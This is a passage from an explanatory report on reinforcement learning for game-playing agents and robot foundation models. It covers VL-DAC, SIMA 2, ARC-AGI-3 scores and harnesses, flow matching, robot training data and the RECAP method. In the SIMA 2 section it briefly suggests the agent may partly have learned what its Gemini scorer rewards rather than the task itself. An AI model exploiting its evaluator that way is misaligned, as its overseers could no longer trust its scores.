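where A is the advantage of the command and the clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, the algorithm gains nothing by raising a token's probability more than 20 percent. One lucky episode therefore can't change the model very much.

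An alternative method, LOOP, gives every token in an episode the same advantage, as GRPO does, so when the model reaches the box, any wrong turns it took on the way also become more likely. On four navigation tasks, Bredis and colleagues found that LOOP stopped improving after 15,000 to 30,000 steps. Their own method, VL-DAC, kept improving and reached a success rate up to 34 percentage points higher.

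### From practised worlds to unfamiliar ones

Bredis and colleagues used four kinds of simulator: navigation in 3D rooms, a card game, household tasks and an online shop. They trained a separate copy of the model in each simulator, usually for 25,000 to 50,000 steps. A run of 50,000 steps took 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The method reached high success rates in five of the six navigation, card and household tasks, including 98 percent in OneRoom.

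They then tested the trained models on tasks the models had not practised. On BALROG, a collection of video games that require long sequences of decisions, the model's score rose from 3.9 to 6.0 percent after practice on the household tasks alone. The paper correctly describes this as a 50 percent relative gain, but the increase is only two percentage points, and scores varied by about one point between runs. On a route-planning test based on videos of real interiors, the score rose from 30.9 to 32.5 percent in a single run.

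The evidence on computer use is weaker still. Because of the cost, training in the online shop lasted only 2,000 steps. Afterwards, the model's accuracy at predicting the next action on a web page rose from 6.2 to 6.4 percent. It did slightly better at describing pages, but slightly worse at answering questions about them when it didn't use step-by-step reasoning.

So the model learned the environments it practised in through RL, but fairly little of this learning carried over. A larger model or more varied practice might do better. Bredis and colleagues say their method still has difficulty when rewards are very sparse or a task requires long-term memory. They compared their models only with other models, not with people.

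DeepMind's SIMA 2 had much broader training. It is a Gemini Flash-Lite model that watches the screen and controls a virtual keyboard and mouse, with no access to the game's internal data. DeepMind trained it in three research simulators and seven commercial games, including the space exploration game No Man's Sky and the Viking survival game Valheim. Most of the training data came from people playing these games. After imitation learning on this data, DeepMind applied RL to tasks whose completion a program could check, for example by reading a message on the screen.

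In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to people who knew the games well. But the people had to meet the same time limits, and some tasks allowed only three seconds. They did better when DeepMind removed the limits, especially in combat.

DeepMind also tested the agent on two games that it had left out of training, Minecraft and ASKA, another Viking survival game. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in both. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 succeeded at least once at 26 of the 50 kinds of task tested, while SIMA 1 did so at two. These results are for the finished agent, so they don't separate the effect of RL from that of the human demonstrations.

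To see how hard these tasks were, DeepMind recruited people who had played other video games but not ASKA or Minecraft, and gave them written instructions on the controls and basic rules. On their first attempts, they completed about 32 percent of the sampled ASKA tasks and 19 percent of the sampled Minecraft tasks. *SIMA 2* describes the agent as approaching this level, but warns against reading too much into the comparison, because people failed mostly by running out of time, whereas the agent failed by exploring badly. The agent also had an advantage in Minecraft, since Gemini was pretrained on a great deal of text and images about the game.

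The human players improved quickly. DeepMind measured only first attempts because a player learns a game's rules and layout within two or three tasks and then no longer counts as a beginner. SIMA 2's weights don't change as it plays, so DeepMind had to retrain it to get this kind of improvement.

### Letting the agent practise in a new game

DeepMind's agent SIMA 2 attempted a fixed set of tasks in the game ASKA, such as picking berries and putting out a campfire. A separate Gemini model scored a recording of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. DeepMind trained the agent on its scored attempts and repeated the process. At the start, the agent succeeded on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. By the end, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for several hours or more.

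This experiment comes closest of any here to the claim that a broadly trained system can practise an unfamiliar task and reach human level. The agent began with some relevant skills from similar games, but it got no human demonstrations of ASKA. The same Gemini scoring system provided both the training signal and the final results, so the agent may partly have learned what that system rewards. DeepMind also ran a more reassuring test, in which another Gemini model chose the practice tasks and a person then instructed the trained agent to progress through the game. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. DeepMind plots the improvement on the fixed tasks by round of training, so the plot doesn't show how many hours of play it took.

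SIMA 2 also improved in settings where it had not practised. Genie 3, a Google model, generates realistic scenes that a player can move through. SIMA 2 practised finding things in Genie 3's city scenes, often gaining 25 points or more, and then did better on most tasks in natural landscapes. These were mainly navigation tasks, so it was using much the same skill in a new setting.

### ARC-AGI-3 as a test of learning on the spot

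The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar game while playing it. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the controls do or how to win, and the picture changes only when the player acts. A player might press a key, see a block slide to the right, and guess that the aim is to cover a matching shape. The first level is easy, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

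The language models that take the test have fixed weights, so they learn the game only within the session, not through RL on it. The result is still relevant because earlier RL may have taught the models how to explore and test their guesses.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the benchmark's makers, expressed the hope that the scoring would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn. For each level, the score is based on

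S = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the system takes and h is the human baseline, the median number among people who completed that level on their first encounter with the game. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model needs 20, it gets 25 percent, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. If it needs 50, it gets 4 percent. The foundation normally stops a model that exceeds five times the human number. There is a small bonus for beating the baseline, but it cannot make up for unfinished levels.

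Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. A model that finishes only the first three levels, with twice the human number of actions, would score (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 25 percent, or 10 percent, for that game. The final score is the average over all games.

The foundation tested 486 members of the public, with ten people trying each game. Attempts could last up to 30 minutes, and the median successful attempt took about eight. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level. The common claim that humans can solve all of ARC-AGI-3 therefore means only that each game met this threshold, though six or more people solved many of the games. People who got stuck on a level don't affect its baseline. OpenAI later used records from the public demonstration games to estimate the average tester's score at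 48 percent, so a score of 100 percent is well above what an ordinary person would get.

### From 0.5 to 99.9 percent

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1 percent. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a top score of 0.37 percent, with the second-best of ten human players as the baseline. The foundation's revised paper of April gives 0.50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Scores then rose quickly. The table shows results on 55 "semi-private" games, which are unpublished and which the foundation uses to test commercial models.

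| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The September results seem to be the highest so far, as of early October 2026.

A *harness* is the software that passes the game's output to the model and the model's replies back to the game. It also determines what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history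 exceeded 175,000 characters.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old moves, used *compaction*, which summarizes earlier parts of the session when it gets too long. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. The public games are easier than the semi-private ones, so the 38.3 percent is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 30.2 percent.

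François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, accepted the general point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer. The foundation now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for all companies and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own memory features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

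According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter at every level of reasoning effort, and between 17.5 and 62.7 percent with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored the 96.7 percent with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above the best Standard result. TNW also criticizes the widely reported comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent because the two models used different harnesses.

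The Standard harness is better for comparing models with each other, but the Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because people remember what they were thinking one move ago. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about 52 percent fewer per level on average. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation describes this on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

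The foundation had expected AI systems to remain less efficient than people for longer. It thought a model might eventually solve the games but would need many more actions to explore them. Instead, the leading models tend either to fail or to work out the rules and then finish about as efficiently as a person. Astra's notes give some idea of how it does this. It used a compact notation of its own to record positions, what each control did and the planned order of moves.

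However, Astra cost far more than people did. The 99.9 percent run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before small bonuses. The games are also fully predictable and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

### Could earlier training on similar games explain the scores?

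A developer could generate thousands of puzzle games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them by RL, which would give the model a lot of relevant practice before the test. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks something like this happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. When Google's Gemini 3 solved one of those earlier puzzles, its reasoning used the benchmark's numbering of colours, although the prompt had not mentioned the numbering or the benchmark's name.

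ARC-AGI-3's private games are harder than its public ones and largely based on different rules. Its designers also checked that games were distinct by testing whether one program could solve two of them while being much shorter than two separate solutions. These precautions make it difficult to memorize answers, but they don't prevent a model from getting better at this type of game in general.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. ARC Prize attributes the model's lead to better reasoning. But on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 beat its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by a much smaller margin and was level with two other models. It stated the rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus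 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this is consistent with training on similar games, though his results can't show what data Anthropic used.

For GPT-6 Astra, the question is open. Training can't explain the difference between its two scores, because the model was the same both times. But it could explain a good part of the rise in the Standard harness from 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 percent for Astra. ARC Prize analyzes how Astra played but doesn't examine what it was trained on. Outside the benchmark, OpenAI points to a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. This is some evidence that OpenAI's models can handle new games, but it is a single demonstration, and the game is a sequel to a well-known one.

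Even if Astra did practise on thousands of similar games, it still had to discover the rules of each private game, and it did so in fewer actions than most people who succeeded. Many of those people had presumably played video games before too. The score is therefore good evidence that Astra learns new puzzle games of this kind efficiently. Its value as evidence about learning other things depends on what was in the training data, which only OpenAI knows.

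### How much practice models and people needed

| System and task | The system's practice on the task | People's practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bredis and colleagues, navigation, card and household tasks | 25,000 to 50,000 actions per world | Not measured | No comparison with people |
| *SIMA 2*, first attempts in ASKA and Minecraft | None | None | Agent "approaching" people's 32% and 19% |
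| *SIMA 2*, after practice in ASKA | Several rounds of its own play | Several hours or more | Agent's average score higher |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, with the Provider Adapter | The scored attempt only | The scored attempt only | Astra used about half as many actions per level |

Only Astra's result here counts practice in the same unit for people and AI systems, and it concerns learning within a session. For RL that changes the weights, the figures are only suggestive. A person making one move per second would take 50,000 steps in about 14 hours, and it is hard to imagine anyone needing that long to learn to walk to a red box.

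The winner of the 2025 ARC-AGI-3 preview competition was a small network that used RL to learn which actions would change the picture. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58 percent on three hidden games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes its approach as trying as many actions as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination. The competition's limits allowed up to 96,000 steps per game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). In one of the public games, people need fewer than five actions for the first level and about 50 for the sixth. Neither this network nor the Atari network that Lake and colleagues compared with a professional gamer had broad pretraining. None of these studies compares the hours of RL a pretrained multimodal model needs to master a new game with the hours a person needs.

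## How robot foundation models are built and trained

RL needs some early successes, so developers of robot models begin with imitation. They take a pretrained vision-language model, which processes images and text, add a part that produces movements, and train the combination on recordings of people doing tasks. The result is called a *vision-language-action model* (VLA). The better it performs before practice begins, the less it has to improve through RL.

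### One control cycle

Physical Intelligence's π0.6 and π0.7 have much the same structure. Each has a *backbone* of about 4 billion parameters, which comes from Google's open vision-language model Gemma 3, and a smaller *action expert* of 860 million parameters, which produces the movements. Going by the descriptions in Amin and colleagues and *π0.7*, a robot that has to make an espresso repeats these steps:

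1. A camera between the arms and one on each wrist take pictures, and sensors report the positions of the joints and grippers. π0.7 can also use a rear camera and up to six earlier frames from each camera, taken one second apart.
2. The model writes a short description of the next sub-task, such as "pick up the coffee cup". In π0.7, a second model of the same design does this. The description changes less often than the movements do.
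3. The backbone processes the pictures, the joint positions and the text.
4. The action expert, which has access to the backbone's internal activity, produces a *chunk* of 50 consecutive actions. Each action is a set of target positions for the joints and grippers.
5. A simple controller moves the joints towards these targets, at a rate of 50 actions per second.
6. After 15 or 25 actions, π0.7 replaces the rest of the chunk with a new one.

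A chunk therefore covers one second, and the robot gets a new one two or three times a second.

The action expert exists mainly for speed. A robot with two six-jointed arms and two grippers needs 14 numbers per action, or 700 per chunk. A language model could write these out as tokens, one after another, but that is slow. The action expert produces all 700 together in a few passes. In *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025), Physical Intelligence compares the action expert to the brain's motor cortex.

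Adding an untrained part to a pretrained model could disrupt what the model has already learned. The developers therefore keep the action expert's errors from changing the backbone's weights. The backbone learns about movement separately, by predicting actions as tokens, much as it learned to predict words.

### Flow matching

An action expert shouldn't simply learn the average of the demonstrated actions. Suppose a mug stands between the gripper and a spoon, and half of the demonstrators reach around it on the left and half on the right. If left is −1 and right is +1, a network that minimizes squared error will predict 0, and the gripper will hit the mug.

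*Flow matching* avoids this by training the network to turn random numbers into an action in several small steps. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, give the objective for LingBot-VLA, an open model from the company Robbyant. Physical Intelligence's models use essentially the same one. Training minimizes the average of

‖v(A_s, O, s) − (A − ε)‖², where A_s = sA + (1 − s)ε

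Here A is the chunk of actions from a demonstration, and ε is noise, a set of random numbers the same size as A. A_s is a mixture of the two, where s runs from 0 to 1. It equals ε at s = 0 and A at s = 1. O stands for the images, joint positions and instruction. The network outputs a velocity v, which is the direction and speed the mixture should move to become the actions.

In the mug example, A is a single number. Suppose the demonstrator went right (A = 1), the random number is −0.4 and s is 0.25. The mixture is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−0.4), or −0.05, and the correct velocity is 1 − (−0.4), or 1.4. If the network outputs 1.0, the squared error is 0.16, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

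When the robot is working there is no demonstration to aim for. The action expert starts from a random number, calculates a velocity, moves a fifth of the way at that velocity, and repeats this until it has taken five steps, the number π0.7 uses. For the mug, a perfectly trained network would give the velocity v = [tanh(sx/(1 − s)²) − x]/(1 − s) at position x. Starting from 0.5, the steps are:

| s | Position | Velocity |
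|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | −0.34 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | +0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | +1.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | +2.02 |
| 1 | 1.00 | |

The position first drifts towards the middle, because the noise could then belong to a demonstration on either side. As s grows, a position slightly to the right becomes strong evidence for a right-hand demonstration, and the velocity turns to the right. A start at −0.5 would follow the mirror-image path and end at −1. The gripper therefore passes on each side about half the time and almost never goes through the middle.

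Flow matching makes RL harder to apply. PPO, the algorithm that Bredis and colleagues used for screen tasks, needs the probability of an action before and after an update, which is hard to calculate for a flow-matching model. Amin and colleagues instead give the policy an extra input that marks actions as better or worse than expected.

### Why robots act in chunks

At 50 actions per second, a model that chose each action separately would have 20 milliseconds to process the images and choose the next action. If it outputs actions in chunks instead, the robot can keep moving while the model computes the next chunk. Chunks also make the movement consistent. If the model drew a new random number for every action, the robot might start to pass the mug on its left side and then switch to its right.

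The model still takes time to compute each chunk, and the arms keep moving in the meantime. If a new chunk takes 200 milliseconds, the robot carries out ten more actions from the old one before the new one is ready. If the new chunk didn't account for those ten actions, it would start from a position the arm has already left, and the arm could jerk. π0.7 therefore receives the actions the robot is about to carry out and produces a continuation of them. Its developers trained it with simulated delays of up to 12 actions, or 240 milliseconds.

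This keeps the movement smooth but doesn't make the robot react sooner. Suppose the robot requests a new chunk every 25 actions and a cup slips just after the cameras have taken their pictures. The cameras take the next pictures half a second later, and with a delay of 200 milliseconds, the robot responds about 0.7 seconds after the slip.

### Other designs

Some developers separate planning from movement more strictly. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 consists of a reasoning model that plans a task and gives instructions, and a VLA that carries them out. *Harness VLA* (2026) describes a similar system, in which an AI agent with a memory directs a VLA whose weights stay fixed. For two-armed tasks, the system uses a version of LingBot-VLA for the parts that involve contact with objects. Separating the two functions lets developers improve the planner without retraining the VLA. However,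 a good plan is of little use if the VLA can't make one of the movements it requires.

Others build the policy on a model pretrained to generate video. To predict the next few seconds of someone pouring water, a model must have learned something about how water moves, which captions rarely describe. The policy must then find the movements that would produce the predicted scene. There is some evidence that having a predicted scene makes learning to choose movements easier. π0.7 can use generated pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, and it trained much faster when it received such pictures.

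LingBot-VLA 2.0, presented in *From Foundation to Application* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), combines the two approaches. It keeps a vision-language backbone but is also trained to predict the future. Two networks guide these predictions, one by representing the content of video and the other by estimating depth.

### Why imitation stalls

As in the example of the bent cardboard flap, one mistake by an imitating policy tends to lead to another. Suppose a task takes T decisions and the policy makes a mistake on each with probability ε. If it always recovers immediately, the expected number of bad decisions is εT. If it never recovers, every decision after the first mistake is also bad, and the expected number is about εT²/2. For a task with 100 decisions and a 0.1 percent chance of a mistake on each, the expected number is 0.1 with recovery and about 5 without it. Doubling the length of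 the task doubles the expected number with recovery and roughly quadruples it without.

Long tasks are also hard because, as in a long chain of reasoning, the robot has to succeed at every stage. To make an espresso, it must pick up the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee), fill it, press the coffee down, lock the portafilter into the machine, and so on. If a task has ten stages and the robot succeeds at each 95 percent of the time, it completes the whole task about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). To complete the whole task 95 percent of the time, it would need to succeed at each stage about 99.5 percent of the time.

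This assumes that the robot gets only one try at each stage. If it could notice a failure and retry once with the same chance of success, it would complete the task about 97.5 percent of the time. Recovering from mistakes is therefore very valuable, but skilled demonstrators make few mistakes, so their demonstrations contain few recoveries. Developers may also remove some of those recoveries from the data. For each task in their main test, Wu, Lu and colleagues recorded 150 demonstrations and kept the 130 best-executed ones, judged partly by smoothness. This makes sense because a policy will copy bad habits along with good ones, but it probably removes some useful examples of a person making a mistake and fixing it.

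People can supply the missing examples by taking over when the robot gets into trouble. Amin and colleagues found this useful for correcting large mistakes, but point out that it is disruptive and that even experts can't use it to improve qualities such as the robot's overall speed. The robot can improve such qualities by practicing with a reward.

### Where the training data come from

Developers have several ways to record people doing tasks, and they generally combine them with data from the web.

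| Source | What it provides | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The robot's own images and movements | Every hour requires a robot and an operator |
| Wearable or hand-held grippers | Images and gripper movements, without a robot | The device gets in the way of natural work |
| Human video | Ordinary work in many different places | Software has to estimate the movements |
| Web images and text | Knowledge of objects and language | No robot movements |

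Teleoperation data most closely matches what the robot will have to do. For LingBot-VLA, Wu, Lu and colleagues used about 20,000 hours of it, from nine kinds of two-armed robot. Operators controlled one of these robots through virtual-reality equipment and another by moving a matching pair of arms. Much of the data robots generate is unusable. For LingBot-VLA 2.0, Wu, Wang and colleagues collected about 90,000 hours on 20 kinds of robot and kept 50,000. They discarded recordings in which the robot's movements jumped abruptly or it stood still more than 95 percent of the time. People also checked that the joint readings matched the video.

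These robots have different numbers of joints, so the model needs a common format. LingBot-VLA 2.0 represents every action as a list of 55 numbers, with fixed places for the arms, grippers, fingers, waist, head and wheeled base. If a robot has no waist, the waist places are filled with placeholder values. The same format can hold movements from human video.

Wearable grippers are cheaper to scale for collecting data because they don't tie up a robot. The news article *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* reports that the robotics company Generalist uses "data hands", pincers that a person wears while working, and claims to have collected more than half a million hours of interaction data. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues argue in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) that such devices make it hard for people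 to work naturally. They prefer to record bare hands with cameras.

A video of bare hands contains no commands that a robot could copy, so Wu, Wang and colleagues used software to estimate the camera's movement and the hands' positions in each frame of first-person videos. They combined these estimates into a path for each hand. They then removed paths with sudden jumps or physically impossible poses, keeping 10,000 of about 20,000 hours. One of the checks required a valid hand position in only 20 percent of a video's frames, so some of the remaining data may still be patchy.

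Web data help a robot understand an instruction such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate", even if nobody has demonstrated the task, but they don't show how hard to squeeze the fruit.

### What improves as the data grow

Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) reports the largest of these scaling studies. The company had 270,000 hours of recordings from homes, warehouses and workplaces, and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. It pretrained models on different amounts of this data, trained each further on 16 sets of tasks, and measured how far the predicted next actions were from those in recordings it had held back. The error fell as a power law:

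L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

where D is the amount of pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results. The exponent α determines how much extra data helps. If it were 0.1, for example, ten times as much data would reduce the error by about 21 percent. Model size also mattered. A model with 1 billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data early on, while models with 6 and 7 billion continued to improve.

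A policy can have a lower prediction error and still perform worse. In the mug example, a policy that always predicts 0 hits the mug but has an average squared error of 1. One that picks left or right at random avoids the mug but has an average of 2, because it is exactly right half the time and off by 2 the other half. Generalist also reports reverse KL divergence, which better reflects whether a policy commits to one of the options. Generalist suggests that models with high prediction error but low reverse KL produce more varied behaviour, which could help later RL, but it gives no RL results to support this.

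Generalist also tested the models on real robots, with evaluators who didn't know which model they were judging. More pretraining raised the average success rate when each model had only 5.6 hours of further training data for the tasks. The best results, with success rates of up to 99 percent, required both the full pretraining set and more than 550 hours of task data. Generalist made all of these measurements itself.

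Wu, Lu and colleagues measured success on robots more directly. They increased LingBot-VLA's pretraining data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours and tested it on 25 tasks with three kinds of robot. Both the success rate and the share of steps completed kept rising up to 20,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off. But the finished model still completed only about 17 percent of attempts on the full set of 100 tasks. In a separate test of eight tasks on one kind of robot, LingBot-VLA did better with 80 demonstrations per task than Physical Intelligence's π0.5 did with 130. So a better pretrained model may need fewer demonstrations, although 80 is still more than a person would usually need.

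Kareer and colleagues, most of whom worked at Physical Intelligence, asked whether more robot data also makes a model better at learning from people. They recorded 14 hours of people doing four tasks, using cameras on the head and wrists. They then fine-tuned π0.5 on a mixture of these recordings and robot data for the most similar tasks. In each case, only the human recordings contained the thing that was new:

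| Task | New element | Robot data only | With human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | Unfamiliar kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | Unfamiliar room | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

In a web post on the study, *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), Physical Intelligence describes the improvement as roughly twofold. The scores for the spice rack and the dresser do roughly double, but the average of the four scores rises from about 42 to 66 percent, a factor of 1.6.

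The benefit of the human recordings depended on how varied the robot pretraining was. The recordings didn't help when the model had none of Physical Intelligence's robot pretraining data, or only a quarter of its variety. They helped considerably with three quarters or more, and adding data from other kinds of robot helped further. On the egg task, more robot pretraining eventually stopped helping the model trained without human recordings, but kept helping the model trained with them. Kareer and colleagues also found that varied pretraining made the network's internal representations of human hands and robot arms overlap more, which may explain why it could use recordings of people to control a robot.

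For the egg and dresser tasks, the human recordings were almost as useful as a similar amount of data from the target robot, but they were clearly less useful for clearing the table. In the egg task, however, the robot already knew how to pick up eggs and put them in cartons. The recordings taught it where each egg should go, not a new way of moving its hands.

Kareer and colleagues also checked whether the recordings of people had improved the robot's planning or its movements, and found that it needed both improvements. When they used the recordings to train only the planner, it correctly produced the instruction to pick up a spice bottle, but the movement part sometimes reached for one that was already on the tray. When they used them to train only the movement part, the planner kept producing the instruction to pick up a bottle long after the robot had done so. This suggests that in designs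 with a separate planner, both parts may need training when a task changes.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks robots have far too little data for a breakthrough like ChatGPT's to happen soon. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot data he knew of covered about one year. He argues that collecting a robot dataset of comparable size would take 100,000 years at the current rate.

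Data collection has sped up a lot since then. Generalist's 270,000 hours come to about 31 years, and the half a million hours used to train its later GEN-1 model come to about 57. That reduces the gap from a factor of 100,000 to about 1,750. At 10,000 hours a week, closing it would take around 1,700 years, but if the rate doubled every year, it would take about 11. These totals are generous, because many of the hours come from wearable devices, and Goldberg was looking for video combined with robot commands. The 50,000 hours of robot data used to train LingBot-VLA 2.0 come to less than six years.

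It is also unclear whether robots need 100,000 years of data, although Goldberg's comparison shows how little movement data exist. An hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of folding laundry, and a VLA starts from a backbone already trained on web data, so it doesn't need robot data to learn what a mug is.

Generalist's own results don't really support its opposite claim, that robotics is "no longer limited by data". The error was still falling as data increased, the best robots needed hundreds of hours of task data, and the company found that quality and diversity matter more than volume. Goldberg's own company, Ambi Robotics, illustrates the last point. Over four years, its machines recorded 22 years of data while sorting more than 100 million packages, but sorting packages is a small part of what a general-purpose robot would have to do.

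Another possible source of data is YouTube, which has about 35,000 years of video, but Goldberg argues that nobody can yet recover precise 3D movements from ordinary 2D footage. Kareer and colleagues only partly answer this objection, because their volunteers wore cameras, repeated set tasks and tried to keep their hands in view. Goldberg would rather combine learned models with conventional engineering, so that robots become useful sooner and collect data as they work. He expects models that learn everything from data to work better eventually, so he disagrees with the optimists mainly about how long that will take.

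### Whether dexterity needs touch

Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, which created the Roomba, objects to the kind of data that developers collect. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that current humanoid robots won't become dexterous, despite the large sums investors are spending to train them, because human dexterity depends on touch, which cameras don't record. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that Brooks called the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

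Brooks is right that much of the data leaves out touch. The π∗0.6 robot, for example, has no touch sensors. The recordings that Kareer and colleagues made also left out how far each hand was open, which was too hard to estimate from video, so the model had to learn when to close its gripper from robot data alone. A picture of fingers around a glass looks much the same whether the grip is firm or about to fail. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

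However, robots without touch sensors can already make espresso and fold boxes, so touch isn't necessary for every task that requires some dexterity. Joint positions also provide a little indirect information about contact. If a gripper stops before fully closing, it has probably caught hold of something. If an operator can teleoperate a robot through a task without feeling what it touches, vision must be enough for that task, at least at the operator's speed. Brooks's argument is stronger for tasks that people do quickly or without looking, such as finding a key in a pocket.

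Developers can also add the missing sensors. Wu, Wang and colleagues cite ForceVLA and ForceVLA2, which combine force measurements with images and language, and MoDE-VLA, which also uses touch signals for two-handed work. An extra sensor will probably help more with some tasks than others. When Kareer and colleagues added wrist cameras to their human recordings, the robot improved at tidying the dresser and clearing the table, but not at the other two tasks. To test touch in a similar way, researchers could train the same policy with and without touch data and compare the two versions on tasks where the hand blocks the camera's view.

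## Reinforcement learning on real robots

Robots trained only by imitation are rarely reliable and fast enough for a café or a factory, so developers also let them practise. Because practice on a real robot is slow, a useful method has to work with hundreds of attempts rather than millions.

### How RECAP works

The box-folding robot learned by a method called RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". As Amin and colleagues describe it, the developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on demonstrations of one task. They then go through one or more rounds of practice:

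1. Robots attempt the task. In some attempts the robot works alone, and in others an operator watches and takes over when something goes wrong. A person records whether each attempt succeeded.
2. The developers train the value function on all the data they have for the task, so that it predicts how many steps remain.
3. They calculate the advantage of each action. If it is above a threshold, they mark the action as positive, and otherwise as negative. Corrections by the operator always count as positive.
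4. They train the policy on all of the data, good and bad, with the mark as an extra line of text in its input.
5. When the robot next works, its input always contains the positive mark.

The reward in an attempt of T steps is

- r_t = −1 for every step before the last
- r_T = 0 if the attempt succeeded
- r_T = −C if it failed, where C is a large number

At any moment in a successful attempt, the remaining rewards therefore add up to minus the number of steps left. The developers divide this by the task's maximum length, so that values run from −1 to 0 for tasks of any length. If the maximum is 1,000 steps, a value of −0.3 can mean that about 300 steps remain, or that fewer remain but the attempt may fail.

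The advantage of an action compares the value function's estimate before it with the situation N steps later:

A_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_{t+N−1} + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t)

Here o_t is what the robot observes at step t, and V is the value function's estimate. During practice, Amin and colleagues use N = 50, which is one second of movement.

Suppose the maximum length is 1,000 steps and the value rises from −0.60 to −0.50 over 50 steps. Each step has a reward of −1/1,000, so the rewards add up to −0.05, and the advantage is −0.05 + (−0.50) − (−0.60), or +0.05. The robot has come 100 steps closer to finishing in 50 steps. If the value had risen only to −0.55, the advantage would be zero, because the robot would have progressed as fast as expected. If the robot had fumbled and the value had stayed at −0.60, the advantage would be −0.05.

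A lookahead of one second makes the method depend heavily on the value function. For example, a robot that picks up the portafilter at the wrong angle may not fail until it tries to lock the portafilter into the espresso machine. The bad grasp gets a negative advantage only if the value function can detect the mistake from the camera images a second later.

The threshold doesn't have to be zero. In most of the practice rounds, Amin and colleagues set it so that about 40 percent of the robot's own data counted as positive. For folding T-shirts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they set it so that only about 10 percent did. An action with an advantage of +0.05 could then be labelled negative if enough other actions had higher advantages, so a high threshold mostly favours speed.

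### Why the mark improves the policy

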